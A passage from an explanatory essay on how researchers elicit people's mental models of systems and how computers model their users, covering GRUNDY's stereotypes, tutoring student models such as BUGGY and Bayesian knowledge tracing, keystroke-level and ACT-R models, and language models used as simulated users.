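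Buchner and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. There are 144 combinations of workforce and last output. People who control the factory well spend most of their time near the target, so they see fewer of these combinations than people who control it badly. The questions cover the whole range, so they are easier for someone who has seen more of it. In an experiment with 38 students at the University of Bonn, each student saw between 9 and 28 different combinations in the first 30 turns. Across two experiments, the better controllers had seen fewer combinations, and people who had seen more answered more questions correctly, although these effects appeared only under certain conditions.

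This explanation seems plausible, and it doesn't require two competing kinds of learning. But it doesn't make good control better evidence of a mental model. Anyone who had worked out the rule could answer questions about combinations they had never seen, whereas people who do well only on familiar combinations are probably relying on memory. Buchner and colleagues expected that people who practised long enough might learn the rule and then do well at both tasks, so whether performance is a good substitute for eliciting mental models may depend on how much people have practised.

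Other measures also give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study by St-Cyr and Burns (2002) in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not make better predictions about it. This may be because a diagram can show which parts connect without showing how each part responds to a change, and people need to know both to run a mental model.

People's ratings of their own understanding are another problem. Hoffman and colleagues cite Rozenblit and Keil (2002), among others, for the finding that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Asking them to explain the system can correct this. A researcher who asks "How well do you understand the tutor?" at the start of a session may therefore get a higher rating than one who asks after a teach-back task. In both cases, the rating measures how well people think they understand the system, not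 what they believe about it.

Villareale and Zhu argue that records of play in their smart-speaker game could reveal players' mental models, adding to what players consciously report. The records seem a sensible check on what people say, as long as researchers don't treat them as a direct view of the mental model. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend using more than one method.

### Eighty-eight studies of AI systems

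Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They found that researchers' methods depended more on the type of system and the customs of their research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. This was particularly true of studies of predictive and explainable AI, and of self-driving and driver-assistance vehicles. Different methods can give different results, so an apparent difference between drivers' understanding of their cars and doctors' understanding of a diagnostic program might only reflect the methods researchers use in each field.

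Some studies evaluated people's understanding of a particular system, while others looked for everyday theories about a whole class of systems. For example, *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ganguly, Garika and Johri, 2026) studied what students think about generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. A general belief about generative AI is much harder to score than a belief about a single program, because it may be true of one product and false of another.

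The review also found that many assumptions about mental models went beyond the distinction between functional and structural models. Some studies dealt with analogies or with people's tendency to think of an AI system as a person. The cruise-control method doesn't suit these ideas well. If someone says that a chatbot is like a keen intern, a researcher can't mark the statement true or false without asking what the person expects the chatbot to do as a result. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy offer nine guidelines to help researchers choose their methods more deliberately.

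The workshop proposal by Sanchez and colleagues followed from this review. It divides the methods into interviews and other questioning by the researcher, talk led by the participant (such as thinking aloud), structured judgements (such as prediction tests), and things that participants make or arrange (such as drawings and sorted cards). Sanchez and colleagues doubt that researchers can easily compare results across these groups. Workshop participants will work in pairs, with one using a method of their choice to elicit the other's mental model of a coding agent or an image generator. They will also discuss how to study mental models that keep changing as people use a system, and whether designers could get the same insights another way.

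With newer AI systems, it may also be hard to find an expert's explanation to score people against. Schrills and Franke point out that researchers can't always extract a system's actual workings or present them in a form people can follow. They propose building a mock medical AI with known rules. Participants would see its diagnoses for a series of patients and then assemble its rules from a menu, for instance choosing that high blood glucose together with fatigue makes a diabetes diagnosis more likely. The researcher could then count the correct, missing and wrongly connected parts. Schrills and Franke had not yet tested this, and it would only show how people learn about a system with simple rules. People might form quite different mental models of a large language model.

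### An elicited account that runs

Researchers often record the account they elicit from a person as a transcript, a diagram or a score. When they write it as a computer program, it looks a lot like a user model. *Representing, Running, and Revising Mental Models* (Friedman, Forbus and Sherin, 2018) takes this approach, using interviews in which 21 middle school students explained why summer is warmer than winter. The students were explaining the seasons, not a machine, so "mental model" has its wider psychological sense here. Twelve of them mentioned that the Earth's axis is tilted, but only six used the tilt in an explanation, and none of those explanations was fully accurate.

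A student the researchers call Angela said that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. The interviewer asked whether she had heard that Australia has its winter during Chicago's summer. Angela saw the problem and eventually changed her explanation, saying that the Earth's spin causes the seasons, with summer on the side facing the sun and winter on the side facing away.

Friedman and colleagues wrote a program, TIMBER, to reproduce changes of mind like this one. They gave it a set of beliefs to match Angela's, including that the Earth spins, that its distance from the sun varies, and that distance and sunlight both affect temperature. TIMBER combines such beliefs into possible explanations and chooses the one with the lowest score. Explanations score higher if they are complicated or contain contradictions. At first, the distance explanation scored 56 and the facing explanation scored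 66, so TIMBER chose distance.

The researchers then added the fact about Australia. If the whole Earth warms up as it approaches the sun, Chicago and Australia should have summer at the same time, so the distance explanation now produced four contradictions, each with a penalty of 100 points. Rejecting the new fact would have avoided them but carried a penalty of 1,000 points, the value the researchers had assigned to information from a trusted source. TIMBER switched to the facing explanation, as Angela had.

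TIMBER reproduced the explanations of five students, but Friedman and colleagues coded the students' beliefs by hand from a spreadsheet the interviewers had prepared, and they chose the costs that best matched the students' behaviour. The results show that a process like TIMBER's could produce the students' answers, but the students may have reached them in some other way. Friedman and colleagues think TIMBER does much more computation than a person would.

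They suggest that people hold fragments of knowledge, some of which contradict each other, and assemble them into an explanation when they need one. If so, a person may not have one complete mental model for a researcher to recover. A diagramming task and a prediction task might draw out different fragments, so the results could conflict even if both methods worked perfectly.

TIMBER is an elicited account in the form of a program. Hoffman and colleagues understandably call it a "user model", since it represents what a person knows and can predict how that person will respond to new information. But Angela never used TIMBER. The program simulated an interview that had already taken place, and nothing it computed affected what anyone told her. Friedman and colleagues built it to test a theory of how people revise their beliefs, and they used the same starting beliefs for Angela and another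 student, Deidra.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that a tutoring system could use TIMBER to find inconsistencies in a student's beliefs and choose examples that would help the student notice them. If a tutor asked Angela about Australia because of the beliefs it had stored for her, those beliefs would be a user model, even if they were the same ones Friedman and colleagues had typed in. With a new student, the tutor would have no interviewers' spreadsheet to start from, so it would have to work out her beliefs from her answers during the lesson.

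## What a computer's user model contains, and how tutoring systems build one

A program starts with little information about a new user. It can ask questions, watch what the person does, or assume that they resemble a group it already has a description of. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) compares this to the problem a librarian faces when someone asks for books on China. A child who has just seen a television programme needs different books from a scholar who reads Chinese, so the librarian has to form some idea of the visitor before answering.

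Rich sorted user models along three dimensions. The first is whether the program has one model for everybody or a separate one for each person. For example, many game-playing programs choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will always make the best reply. That is a single model of a typical opponent, fixed in advance, so it belongs with design-time models of users.

The second dimension is whether users state the information or the program infers it from what they do. Rich preferred inference, partly because psychologists had found that people describe themselves unreliably. They tend to mention whatever sets them apart from the group they are in. Borgman and Plute, in *User Models for Information Systems*, think the better method depends on the information. A library user can say what a search is for, but a record of the searches may better indicate the person's skill.

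The third dimension is how long the information stays useful. The topic of a conversation may change within minutes, while someone's knowledge of a subject lasts much longer. A long-term model requires the program to recognise the person when they return. Borgman and Plute point out that a public library catalogue with anonymous users may be able to model them only for a single session.

User models also differ in whether users can inspect them. Kobsa's *User Modeling* (1993) describes UM, a toolkit that treats the model as the user's property. Users can read and change their own models, even if some of them sabotage the contents. Kobsa doubts that this would work for larger models, which might hold many trivial assumptions written in formal logic. Tutoring systems often have a simpler display, and Kay's *Learner Control* mentions several that show learners a "skillometer" of their progress.

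### Ninety stereotypes

GRUNDY, Rich's book recommender, began by asking users to give their name and describe themselves in a few words. It compared those words with its stereotypes, sets of characteristics that tend to go together. The word "athletic", for instance, activated a stereotype called SPORTS-PERSON. By the end of Rich's trial, GRUNDY had 90 stereotypes.

Each stereotype assigned values to characteristics, mostly on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave each value a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The SPORTS-PERSON stereotype set liking for thrills at 5, with a confidence rating of 700, and liking for romance at −5, with a rating of 500. GRUNDY copied these predictions into its record of the user, along with the reason for each one.

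When stereotypes disagreed, GRUNDY took an average weighted by the ratings. One woman's record gave romance a value of 3 with a rating of 696, based only on the stereotype WOMAN. Suppose she had also called herself athletic. Taking the ratings at face value, her new value for romance would be:

(3 × 696 − 5 × 500) ÷ (696 + 500) ≈ −0.3

Because the two stereotypes nearly cancel out, GRUNDY would then have treated her as roughly indifferent to romances, even though she might love or hate them.

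To recommend a book, GRUNDY picked one of the user's more distinctive characteristics at random and collected books that suited it. It then compared each book with its whole record of the user and described the best match, mentioning the features most likely to appeal to them.

In Rich's example, a user named John Greene described himself with words including "humorous", "jewish" and "eccentric". GRUNDY inferred from "jewish" that he was politically liberal and interested in religious questions. It suggested *Earth Angels*, about a girl who almost becomes a nun, and he said it didn't sound good. GRUNDY asked about each of its reasons for the suggestion in turn until he said he wasn't interested in the relationship of man to God, then corrected that entry in its model of him. Two suggestions later, it proposed Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49*, and he said he might like it.

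Rich described GRUNDY's models as inferred, while Borgman and Plute classify them as stated. Both are partly right, because Greene truthfully supplied the word "jewish" and GRUNDY wrongly inferred an interest in religion. A program can therefore ask people about themselves and still form a poor model of them.

Twenty-three people tried GRUNDY. They said they might like 72 per cent of the books it chose using their records (102 of 141), compared with 47 per cent of books chosen at random (54 of 114). But the facts describing the random books were also chosen at random, so some of GRUNDY's advantage may have come from describing books more attractively, not from choosing better ones. The users were also judging descriptions of books they hadn't read.

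The stereotypes changed with experience. At first, the MAN stereotype predicted a strong liking for suspense and very fast plots. Both values fell considerably during the trial, because the men who used GRUNDY were mostly intellectuals who also liked philosophical novels. Even a good stereotype can fail for an individual. GRUNDY predicted that ten of its users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them were. The tenth was not, despite matching three stereotypes that predicted this interest, which was more than most of the other nine had matched.

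### What the student hasn't shown

Stereotypes are less useful to a tutor. Knowing that someone is a beginner isn't enough to choose their next problem, and people's knowledge may not divide neatly into levels. Kobsa cites a study by Sutcliffe and Old (1987), who found that people's familiarity with operating system commands fell into clusters of related commands rather than levels of expertise.

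In *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson trace the field to researchers in the early 1970s who modeled their programs on human tutors. The researchers wanted the programs to notice what a particular student understands, as a human tutor does.

One of the first computer tutors was SCHOLAR, which Jaime Carbonell built to teach South American geography. It stored facts in a network and tagged each one by importance. A tutor can use such tags to estimate what a student knows without asking about every fact. If she can name a minor river in Peru, she can probably name the capital, so the tutor can skip that question. But the guess will be wrong for a student who grew up beside the river and never studied the rest of the country.

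*Student Modelling* (VanLehn, 1987), a review of about 20 systems, classifies SCHOLAR's student model as an overlay. An overlay treats the student's knowledge as part of an expert's knowledge. The tutor has a list of everything an expert in the subject would know and marks which items the student knows. Some overlays give each item a number, such as 1 for mastery, 0.5 for partial mastery and −1 for ignorance.

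Deciding which items to mark as missing is difficult. A student who never uses parentheses may not understand them, or may never have needed them. Burton and Brown (1979), in *An investigation of computer coaching for informal learning activities*, addressed this problem in their coach for an arithmetic game, "How the West Was Won". They reasoned that not using a skill is evidence that a student lacks it only if an expert would have used it in the same position.

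In the game, players race along a board of 70 spaces. On each turn, a player gets three numbers, combines them into an arithmetic expression and moves the number of spaces it equals. A player who lands on a town advances to the next town, and a player who lands at the start of a shortcut moves to its far end. Landing on the opponent usually sends the opponent back two towns.

Burton and Brown describe a student on space 38, with the opponent on 39. The student gets the numbers 2, 1 and 2, writes 2 + 1 × 2 and moves four spaces. Adding parentheses to make (2 + 1) × 2 would have been better, because moving six spaces leads to space 44, the start of a shortcut. The student could also have moved two spaces to a town, or one space to bump the opponent.

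For each skill, the coach counts how many times the student used it and how many times the student missed a chance to use it. If the expert program prefers the shortcut, the student's move adds one to the "used" counts for addition and multiplication, and one to the "missed" counts for parentheses and shortcuts. The student may understand parentheses and have overlooked only the shortcut, but both missed counts go up equally. VanLehn explains that, to allow for this, the coach treats a skill as a weakness only when its missed count is fairly high compared with its used count.

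Even then, the coach doesn't always interrupt. It looks for a weak skill that a better move would illustrate, so it can explain the skill with an example from the current game. Burton and Brown worried that pointing out every mistake would spoil the fun and keep students from learning to find their own errors.

The comparison with an expert also assumes that the student wants to win, but some students only wanted to bump their opponent as often as possible. Their counts were inconsistent, with the same skills often both used and missed. When this happened, the coach reanalysed the whole game under other possible aims to see if one of them explained the moves better. The model could therefore include what a student was trying to do as well as what the student knew.

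### Faulty subtraction

An overlay can represent only what a student lacks. Kass and Finin call its basic assumption "quite wrong", because students also believe things that no expert does, or organise what they know differently. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger is missing the rule for borrowing but is also following a different rule, which an overlay cannot record.

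BUGGY, a program by Brown and Burton (1978), used a catalogue of such rules for subtraction, called bugs, and searched for the bug or pair of bugs that would produce a student's answers. VanLehn describes two of them. In one, the student writes 0 whenever the top digit is 0. In the other, the student subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top.

| | 50 − 28 | 712 − 56 |
|---|---|---|
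| Correct answer | 22 | 656 |
| Writes 0 when the top digit is 0 | 30 | 706 |
| Subtracts the smaller digit from the larger | 38 | 744 |
| Both bugs | 30 | 744 |

The first bug affects 712 − 56 because borrowing for the right-hand column turns the 1 in the middle into a 0. The student then writes 0 in the middle column instead of borrowing again. But a student with both bugs doesn't borrow for the right-hand column, so the 1 stays and the first bug has no effect. The answer is 744, the same as for the second bug alone.

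BUGGY therefore couldn't diagnose two bugs by adding up the errors that each one causes. It had to work out the answers for every pair in advance, which meant about 3,000 pairs for 55 bugs. Burton found students with four bugs at once, and covering those cases the same way would have required about 9 million combinations. A later program, DEBUGGY, started with the bugs that explained some of a student's answers. It paired these with one another, added pairs from a stored list of bugs that other bugs often hide, and kept building on the combinations that best fitted the student's answers.

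Unlike an overlay, this kind of diagnosis describes how the student subtracts. It can also predict the student's exact wrong answer to a new problem. But VanLehn warns that if a student has a bug that isn't in the catalogue, the program may instead report a combination of listed bugs that fits the answers. Students also make careless slips, such as writing 3 for 9 − 5, so BUGGY had to look for a diagnosis that explained most of the answers and treat the others as slips.

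### Knowledge tracing

A tutor can make diagnosis easier by watching each step of a student's work. In a method called model tracing, the tutor has a set of rules for solving problems, including some faulty ones. At each step, it works out every move its rules allow and looks for the one the student made. If the student subtracts 3x from both sides of an equation, for example, the tutor credits her with the rule for collecting terms. VanLehn notes a weakness in this method: the tutor will credit her with the rule even if she guessed the right move.

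Corbett and Anderson (1995), in *Knowledge Tracing*, handled guesses and slips by keeping a probability for each skill. Their method, now known as Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats a skill as something the student either knows or doesn't. It uses four numbers for each skill:

- the prior, which is the probability that the student knows the skill before the first problem
- the learning rate, which is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill will learn it at each opportunity to practise
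- the slip rate, which is the probability that a student who knows the skill will answer wrongly
- the guess rate, which is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill will answer correctly

After each answer, the tutor updates its estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If K is the current estimate that the student knows the skill, then:

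after a correct answer, K becomes K(1 − slip) ÷ [K(1 − slip) + (1 − K) × guess]

after a wrong answer, K becomes K × slip ÷ [K × slip + (1 − K)(1 − guess)]

In both cases, the tutor then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

new estimate = K + (1 − K) × learning rate

The algebra student's tutor estimates a 40 per cent chance that she can solve equations with the unknown on both sides. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the slip rate 0.1 and the guess rate 0.2, and she solves the first problem. The probability that she knew the skill and answered correctly is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. The probability that she didn't know it and guessed correctly is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. The total probability of a correct answer is 0.48, so the new estimate that she knew the skill is 0.36 / 0.48, or 0.75. The learning step raises it to 0.775.

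She gets the second problem wrong. The probability that she knew the skill and slipped is 0.775 × 0.1, or 0.0775, and the probability that she didn't know it and failed to guess is 0.225 × 0.8, or 0.18. The estimate falls to 0.30, and the learning step raises it to 0.37.

| | Before the answer | After the answer | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, correct | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
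| Second problem, wrong | 0.775 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

One correct answer and one wrong answer leave the tutor's estimate of her knowledge slightly below where it started, even though the tutor has twice raised it to allow for learning. With these settings, a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a correct one, because people who don't know the skill are eight times as likely to answer wrongly as people who do, while people who know it are 4.5 times as likely to answer correctly as people who don't.

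Corbett and Anderson's tutor gave students more problems on a skill until the estimate reached 0.95. If the algebra student had solved the second problem, the estimate for her would have been just under that, at about 0.945, and a third correct answer would have raised it to 0.99.

Copied answers, though, are nearly always correct whether or not she knows the skill. If she copies all three from her friend, the tutor still applies a guess rate of 0.2 and moves her on. Its estimate is wrong, despite correct arithmetic, because its assumptions about where answers come from don't hold for her.

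Knowledge tracing has other limits. In its original form, it doesn't model forgetting, so a skill the student knew in May still counts as known in September. It also treats each skill separately, so success with fractions doesn't change the estimate for decimals. And unlike BUGGY, it can't identify what a student who gets a problem wrong is doing instead. VanLehn had distinguished the student models in intelligent tutors, which could solve problems the way the student would, from those in older teaching programs, which could at most give the probability of a correct answer. On its own, knowledge tracing gives only that probability, although Corbett and Anderson combined it with model tracing.

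### How much does a tutor need to know?

By the late 1980s, some researchers thought diagnosing what a student believes was intractable. The number of possible combinations of beliefs grows too fast to search, as BUGGY had shown even for subtraction. Many different sets of beliefs can also produce the same answers. In a subject like history, nobody could list all the mistaken beliefs in advance.

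In *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling*, John Self (1988) agreed that a complete model was out of reach but argued that a tutor needs only the information that would change how it teaches. Suppose an algebra tutor can respond to a mistake only by showing a worked example or setting an easier problem. It has no use for a diagnosis that distinguishes between hundreds of possible misconceptions, because it would respond to most of them in the same way. Self also suggested letting students tell the tutor what it needs to know, for instance by stating their plan before they start, so that it doesn't have to infer it.

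The year before, VanLehn had similarly pointed out that a tutor doesn't need to identify a student's subtraction bug if its only remedy is to teach the whole procedure again. He added that researchers assumed detailed student models would lead to better teaching, but that nobody had checked.

Sleeman and colleagues (1989) tested this in *Studies of Diagnosis and Remediation with High School Algebra Students*. Some students received help aimed at their particular errors, and others had the correct procedure explained again. Both groups improved, but the first did no better than the second. This supports Self, at least for algebra taught in those ways.

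Detailed diagnosis can still be useful. Angela, the student who thought the Earth was closer to the sun in summer, changed her mind when the interviewer mentioned Australia's winter. That fact would not have helped a student who already explained the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis. To choose the right counterexample, a tutor needs to identify the belief it is trying to correct. Self's rule would allow that diagnosis, because it changes what the tutor does next.

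How much detail a student model needs also depends on its use. A tutor that only decides when to move a student to the next topic needs just one number per skill. One that writes explanations using only ideas the student already understands needs a record of which ideas those are.

### Predicting the next answer

Many newer student models are neural networks trained on the records of thousands of students. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech and colleagues, 2015) introduced the approach. The network receives a student's exercises and answers in order. After each answer, it updates a long list of internal numbers and uses them to calculate the probability that the student will get any given exercise right. During training, it can learn that students who do well on one kind of exercise usually do well on another, without anyone specifying how the skills are related.

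Researchers usually compare these systems by AUC, the probability that a system gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. On records from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, Piech and colleagues reported 0.86, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier result, from a version of Bayesian knowledge tracing.

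Much of that gap later disappeared. In *Going Deeper with Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Xiong and colleagues (2016) found that the ASSISTments data contained duplicated records, which made some answers easy to predict. Once these duplicates were removed, the network scored about 0.75. In *How Deep Is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) extended the older method to account for forgetting and differences in students' ability, and to group exercises based on the data. It then predicted answers about as well as the network did.

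The network's internal numbers are also harder to interpret than the algebra student's 37 per cent, because they have no labels and none of them needs to correspond to a skill. A developer can still use the network to estimate how likely a student is to solve a particular problem, and a tutor may need only that estimate to choose the next problem.

Tutors built on large language models often keep no separate estimate of a student's skills, so any adaptation to the student depends on what the model picks up from the conversation so far. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2025) added such an estimate to tutoring dialogues. They had a language model label the skills involved at each turn and judge whether the student had responded correctly. They then trained a language model to predict whether the student's next response would be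 correct, and it outperformed earlier knowledge-tracing methods on two collections of dialogues.

Language models have done less well when they have only a record of right and wrong answers. Hooshyar and colleagues (2025), in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, compared a language model with a deep knowledge tracing network on a large public dataset. The network had an AUC of 0.83, and the language model scored about 6 per cent lower, even after extra training on the task. The language model also sometimes changed its estimates in the wrong direction, for example by lowering its estimate of a skill after a correct answer. The comparison included only one language model, and stronger ones have appeared since.

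These two results are compatible. A language model can read a student's explanation of her reasoning, which contains information that a record of right and wrong answers leaves out. For long records of answers, a small network trained for the purpose may be more accurate and takes much less computing power to run. A tutoring system could use both, with the language model handling the conversation and a separate student model selecting the next skill to practise.

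A high score shows only that a system predicts answers well, and a student can give the same answer for different reasons. If the algebra student always copies from her friend, a network could predict her correct answers very accurately, but those predictions wouldn't show what she can do alone.

None of these student models includes what the learner thinks about the tutor. The algebra student believes the program chooses problems at random, but the 37 per cent refers only to her grasp of equations.

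The distinction is easiest to miss when the lesson is about a machine. VanLehn mentions STEAMER, a project on teaching people about the steam plants of naval ships. A trainee has to build a mental model of the plant to learn how it works, and a tutor tracking the trainee's progress would need a student model that represents that mental model. VanLehn expected such a student model to be very difficult to build. If the trainee wrongly predicts what happens when a valve closes, the mental model may be faulty, or the trainee may have reasoned incorrectly from a correct one. Even a tutor that solved this problem would represent only what the trainee believes about the plant, and the trainee might still not know how the tutor works.

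## Models of users in human-machine design

A tutoring system builds its student model while the student works. The designers of a text editor or a telephone want to know how people will cope with it much earlier, ideally before it is built. They can watch volunteers use a mock-up, but Johnson and Taatgen (2005), in *User Modeling*, point out that such studies are slow and costly. Designers can instead use a model of users, which they can rerun after every revision. They can also trace each error back to its source, which is hard to do with a volunteer.

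The best-known models of this kind come from a group at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre that studied people editing text. In *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, Card, Moran and Newell (1983) described a skilled user's knowledge as goals, operators, methods and selection rules (GOMS). A goal is something the user wants to achieve, such as correcting a manuscript, and is divided into smaller goals, such as making each correction. An operator is a basic act, such as pressing a key, and a method is a sequence of operators that achieves a small goal.

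Selection rules specify which method to use when more than one would work. In Johnson and Taatgen's example, a user can move the cursor to another line by pressing an arrow key repeatedly or by typing a command and the line number. The rule might be to use the command if the target is more than five lines away.

The keystroke-level model is a simpler version for predicting how long a task will take. It has no goals or selection rules, so the designer must specify the method, list its operators, and add up their times.

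### Replacing a five-letter word

Card and colleagues published standard times for each operator. These are the ones needed for a short editing task:

| Operator | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| K: press a key or button (average skilled typist) | 0.20 |
| P: point at something with the mouse | 1.10 |
| H: move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.40 |
| M: prepare mentally | 1.35 |

The program's commands determine the physical operators, but the designer needs some judgement to place the mental operators (Ms). Under Card and colleagues' rules, the designer first puts an M before every command and every keypress that isn't part of the text being typed, then deletes the Ms that fall inside a group of actions a practised user performs as one. For example, a practised user doesn't stop to think between pointing at a word and clicking on it.

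Suppose a user has to replace one five-letter word with another, one line below the last correction. In POET, an editor that works by typed commands, the prediction is:

| Step | Operators | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Jump to the next line | M + K | 1.55 |
| Give the substitute command | M + K | 1.55 |
| Type the new word | 5K | 1.00 |
| Press RETURN to end the new word | M + K | 1.55 |
| Type the old word | 5K | 1.00 |
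| Press RETURN to end the old word | M + K | 1.55 |
| Press RETURN to end the command | K | 0.20 |
| Total | 4M + 15K | 8.40 |

The last keypress has no M because users soon learn to press RETURN twice.

In BRAVO, an editor with a mouse, the user reaches for the mouse, points at the old word, clicks, and moves back to the keyboard. The user then gives the replace command, types the new word, and presses a key to finish. That comes to 2M + 8K + 2H + P, or 6.2 seconds, so BRAVO should save about two seconds.

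When Card and colleagues timed experienced users on this task, the users averaged 7.8 seconds in POET and 5.7 in BRAVO. The model had predicted 8.8 and 6.4, using those users' own typing speeds. It overestimated both times but got the difference between the editors about right.

These predicted times start once the user knows what to do. Users took about 1.8 seconds to read an instruction from the marked-up manuscript, and about 4 seconds in BRAVO, where they also had to find the place on the screen. Adding those averages to the predictions gives 10.2 seconds for each editor, so BRAVO loses its advantage on this task.

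Across 32 combinations of task and program, the typical error was 21 per cent of the average predicted time. Some errors were larger, as when copying a box in one drawing program took 10.5 seconds instead of the predicted 7.5. But errors partly cancel out over longer work, and the typical error for the four text-editing tasks taken together was 5 per cent.

The test conditions favoured the model. The users had months of experience, and Card and colleagues told them which method to use and let them practise it. The researchers also excluded the 31 per cent of attempts in which users made significant errors or used another method. They estimated the 1.35 seconds for an M from the same data, but this probably matters least, because any value from 1.2 to 2 seconds would have given an error of no more than about 23 per cent.

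A model can also predict a task's total time without accurately describing the user's thinking. Card and colleagues had one woman rearrange the same sentence in BRAVO 1,100 times. The model predicted 24.1 seconds, and her first attempt without errors was within 2 per cent of that. But she paused to think 13 times rather than the predicted seven, and her pauses were about half as long as predicted. By her fastest attempt, number 527, she needed about a third of the predicted thinking time.

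Designers often need only the total estimated time for a task, or a comparison of two totals. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, considers adding a delete command to a menu on the Apple Macintosh, where people deleted a file by dragging its icon to a trash can. Without writing any code, a designer can estimate that dragging takes 3.5 seconds and the menu command would take 4.8 seconds, counting only physical actions. The new command would save time only when a window hides the trash can, because moving the window first increases the time for the old method to 6.3 seconds.

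### What novices do

Kieras also estimates how long users with different amounts of experience take to drag a file to the trash. He gives an experienced user two Ms, for a total of 5.9 seconds. A new user gets seven, because beginners look for each item and check the result of every step. Kieras puts the new user's total at 12.6 seconds, though his recommended 1.2 seconds per M gives 11.9.

This imaginary beginner still drags the right icon to the right place, but more slowly. Real beginners might open the file by mistake, or give up because they are afraid of losing something.

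In *What We Know and What We Need to Know*, Briggs (1988) criticised models built from production rules for missing what novices do. A production rule pairs a condition with an action, such as "if the goal is to delete a word and the word is selected, press D". A set of these rules can describe everything a person needs to know to do a task correctly. But a novice may have no rule for the situation on the screen, and may guess or try something that worked on another machine.

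Johnson and Taatgen write that most predictive models start from what an expert knows, although the typical user may not have mastered the task. They want models that start with a novice's knowledge and learn as people do.

A cognitive architecture is a general simulation of human thinking, with built-in limits on memory, perception and movement. A researcher adds the knowledge needed for a particular task and runs the simulation to see what it does. In EPIC, one such architecture, moving the eyes and making a decision each take a fixed amount of time. When researchers used it to simulate people looking for a label in a menu, a version that checked one item at a time was slower than real people. The simulation's times were closer to people's when its eyes moved to the next item while it was still evaluating the last one.

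ACT-R, another architecture, also simulates learning and forgetting. Each fact in its memory has an activation level, which depends partly on how often the simulation has used the fact. ACT-R recalls a fact with low activation more slowly, or fails to recall it. Taatgen used ACT-R to simulate people learning a simplified air traffic control task, in which they direct planes to runways. At first, the simulated beginner has only the written instructions in memory and must recall each one before acting on it, so it is slow and sometimes forgets a step. With practice, ACT-R combines the recalled instruction and the general rule for following instructions into one specific rule, such as "if the arrow points to the right plane, press Enter". The simulation closely matched how people's performance improved over ten trials.

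This partly answers Briggs, since a simulated beginner can now be slow and forgetful and can misunderstand its instructions. It would be harder to simulate someone like Bill, who used his thermostat according to a theory of furnaces that he had not learned from any manual.

### A simulated driver

Salvucci and Macuga (2002), in *Predicting the effects of cellular-phone dialing on driver performance*, used ACT-R to compare four ways of making a call on a real mobile phone. The driver could dial all seven digits, press a single speed-dial number, scroll through a menu of names, or say a name aloud. They wrote a short set of rules for each method and combined them with an existing ACT-R simulation of a driver.

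The simulated driver can't watch the road and the phone at once. When the car is steady, the driver turns to the phone for a few steps, such as pressing the first three digits, and then goes back to steering. The longer the driver looks at the phone, the further the car can drift.

The simulation predicted that voice dialing would disturb steering least, followed by speed dialing, the menu and full manual dialing. Seven people then made the same calls in a driving simulator. Voice dialing took them the longest but disturbed their driving least, as predicted, so a designer who had only timed the calls might have rejected it.

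The other predictions were less accurate. People drifted about twice as far as the simulated driver, and the menu disturbed them about as much as manual dialing, though the simulation had predicted that manual dialing would be much worse. Salvucci and Macuga suspect that people needed longer than the simulation to remember a name's speed number. The correlation between predicted and actual drift was 0.65, which is weak evidence with only four methods to compare.

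### Language models as users

A researcher who uses ACT-R has to write rules for every new task, but a language model can read a web page and choose what to click without such rules. Researchers have therefore started using language models as simulated users. They usually give the model a persona, a short description of an imaginary person to act as.

*AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Amazon's shopping site, one with the usual list of search filters and one with a shorter list, using 500 simulated shoppers for each. Shoppers with the shorter list made 414 purchases, compared with 403 for the others, and an experiment with two million real customers found a difference in the same direction. Lu and colleagues report that the simulated difference is statistically significant, but a gap of 11 purchases between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

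With the usual list, the simulated shoppers took about 6 actions per session, compared with 16 for real customers, who searched and looked at products far more. The simulated shoppers also bought something more often.

*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated shoppers on 20 online shops that had changed their design. It based the shoppers' personas on records of each shop's visitors, including how much they explored and how sensitive they were to price. In 69 per cent of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether visitors would add products to their carts more or less often after the change. Without personas, the figure was 52 per cent, about the same as chance.

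The personas seem to help, but 20 shops is a small sample. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 of the 20 right about 6 per cent of the time. Castelo and colleagues, who work at the e-commerce company Shopify, compared real sales before and after each change rather than assigning customers to the two designs at random. They tried to exclude shops where something else had changed, such as prices, but may have missed other causes of a rise or fall in sales.

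Designers also need to know where people go wrong. In a first-click test, people see a picture of a screen and click where they would start a task. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) asked the language model GPT-4.1 to predict the clicks in 12 such studies, with 3,431 participants. The model's most popular choice matched people's in 71 per cent of tasks. But the overall pattern of clicks differed significantly in 53 per cent, largely because the model put most of its clicks on one element. People clicked on an average of nine different elements per task, and the model on about five.

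Some of the clicks missing from the simulation came from people who had misunderstood a label. Designers run these tests partly to find such misunderstandings, so a simulation that leaves them out can make a confusing page look clear. Simulating people one at a time gave worse results, because nearly all the simulated participants clicked on the same element.

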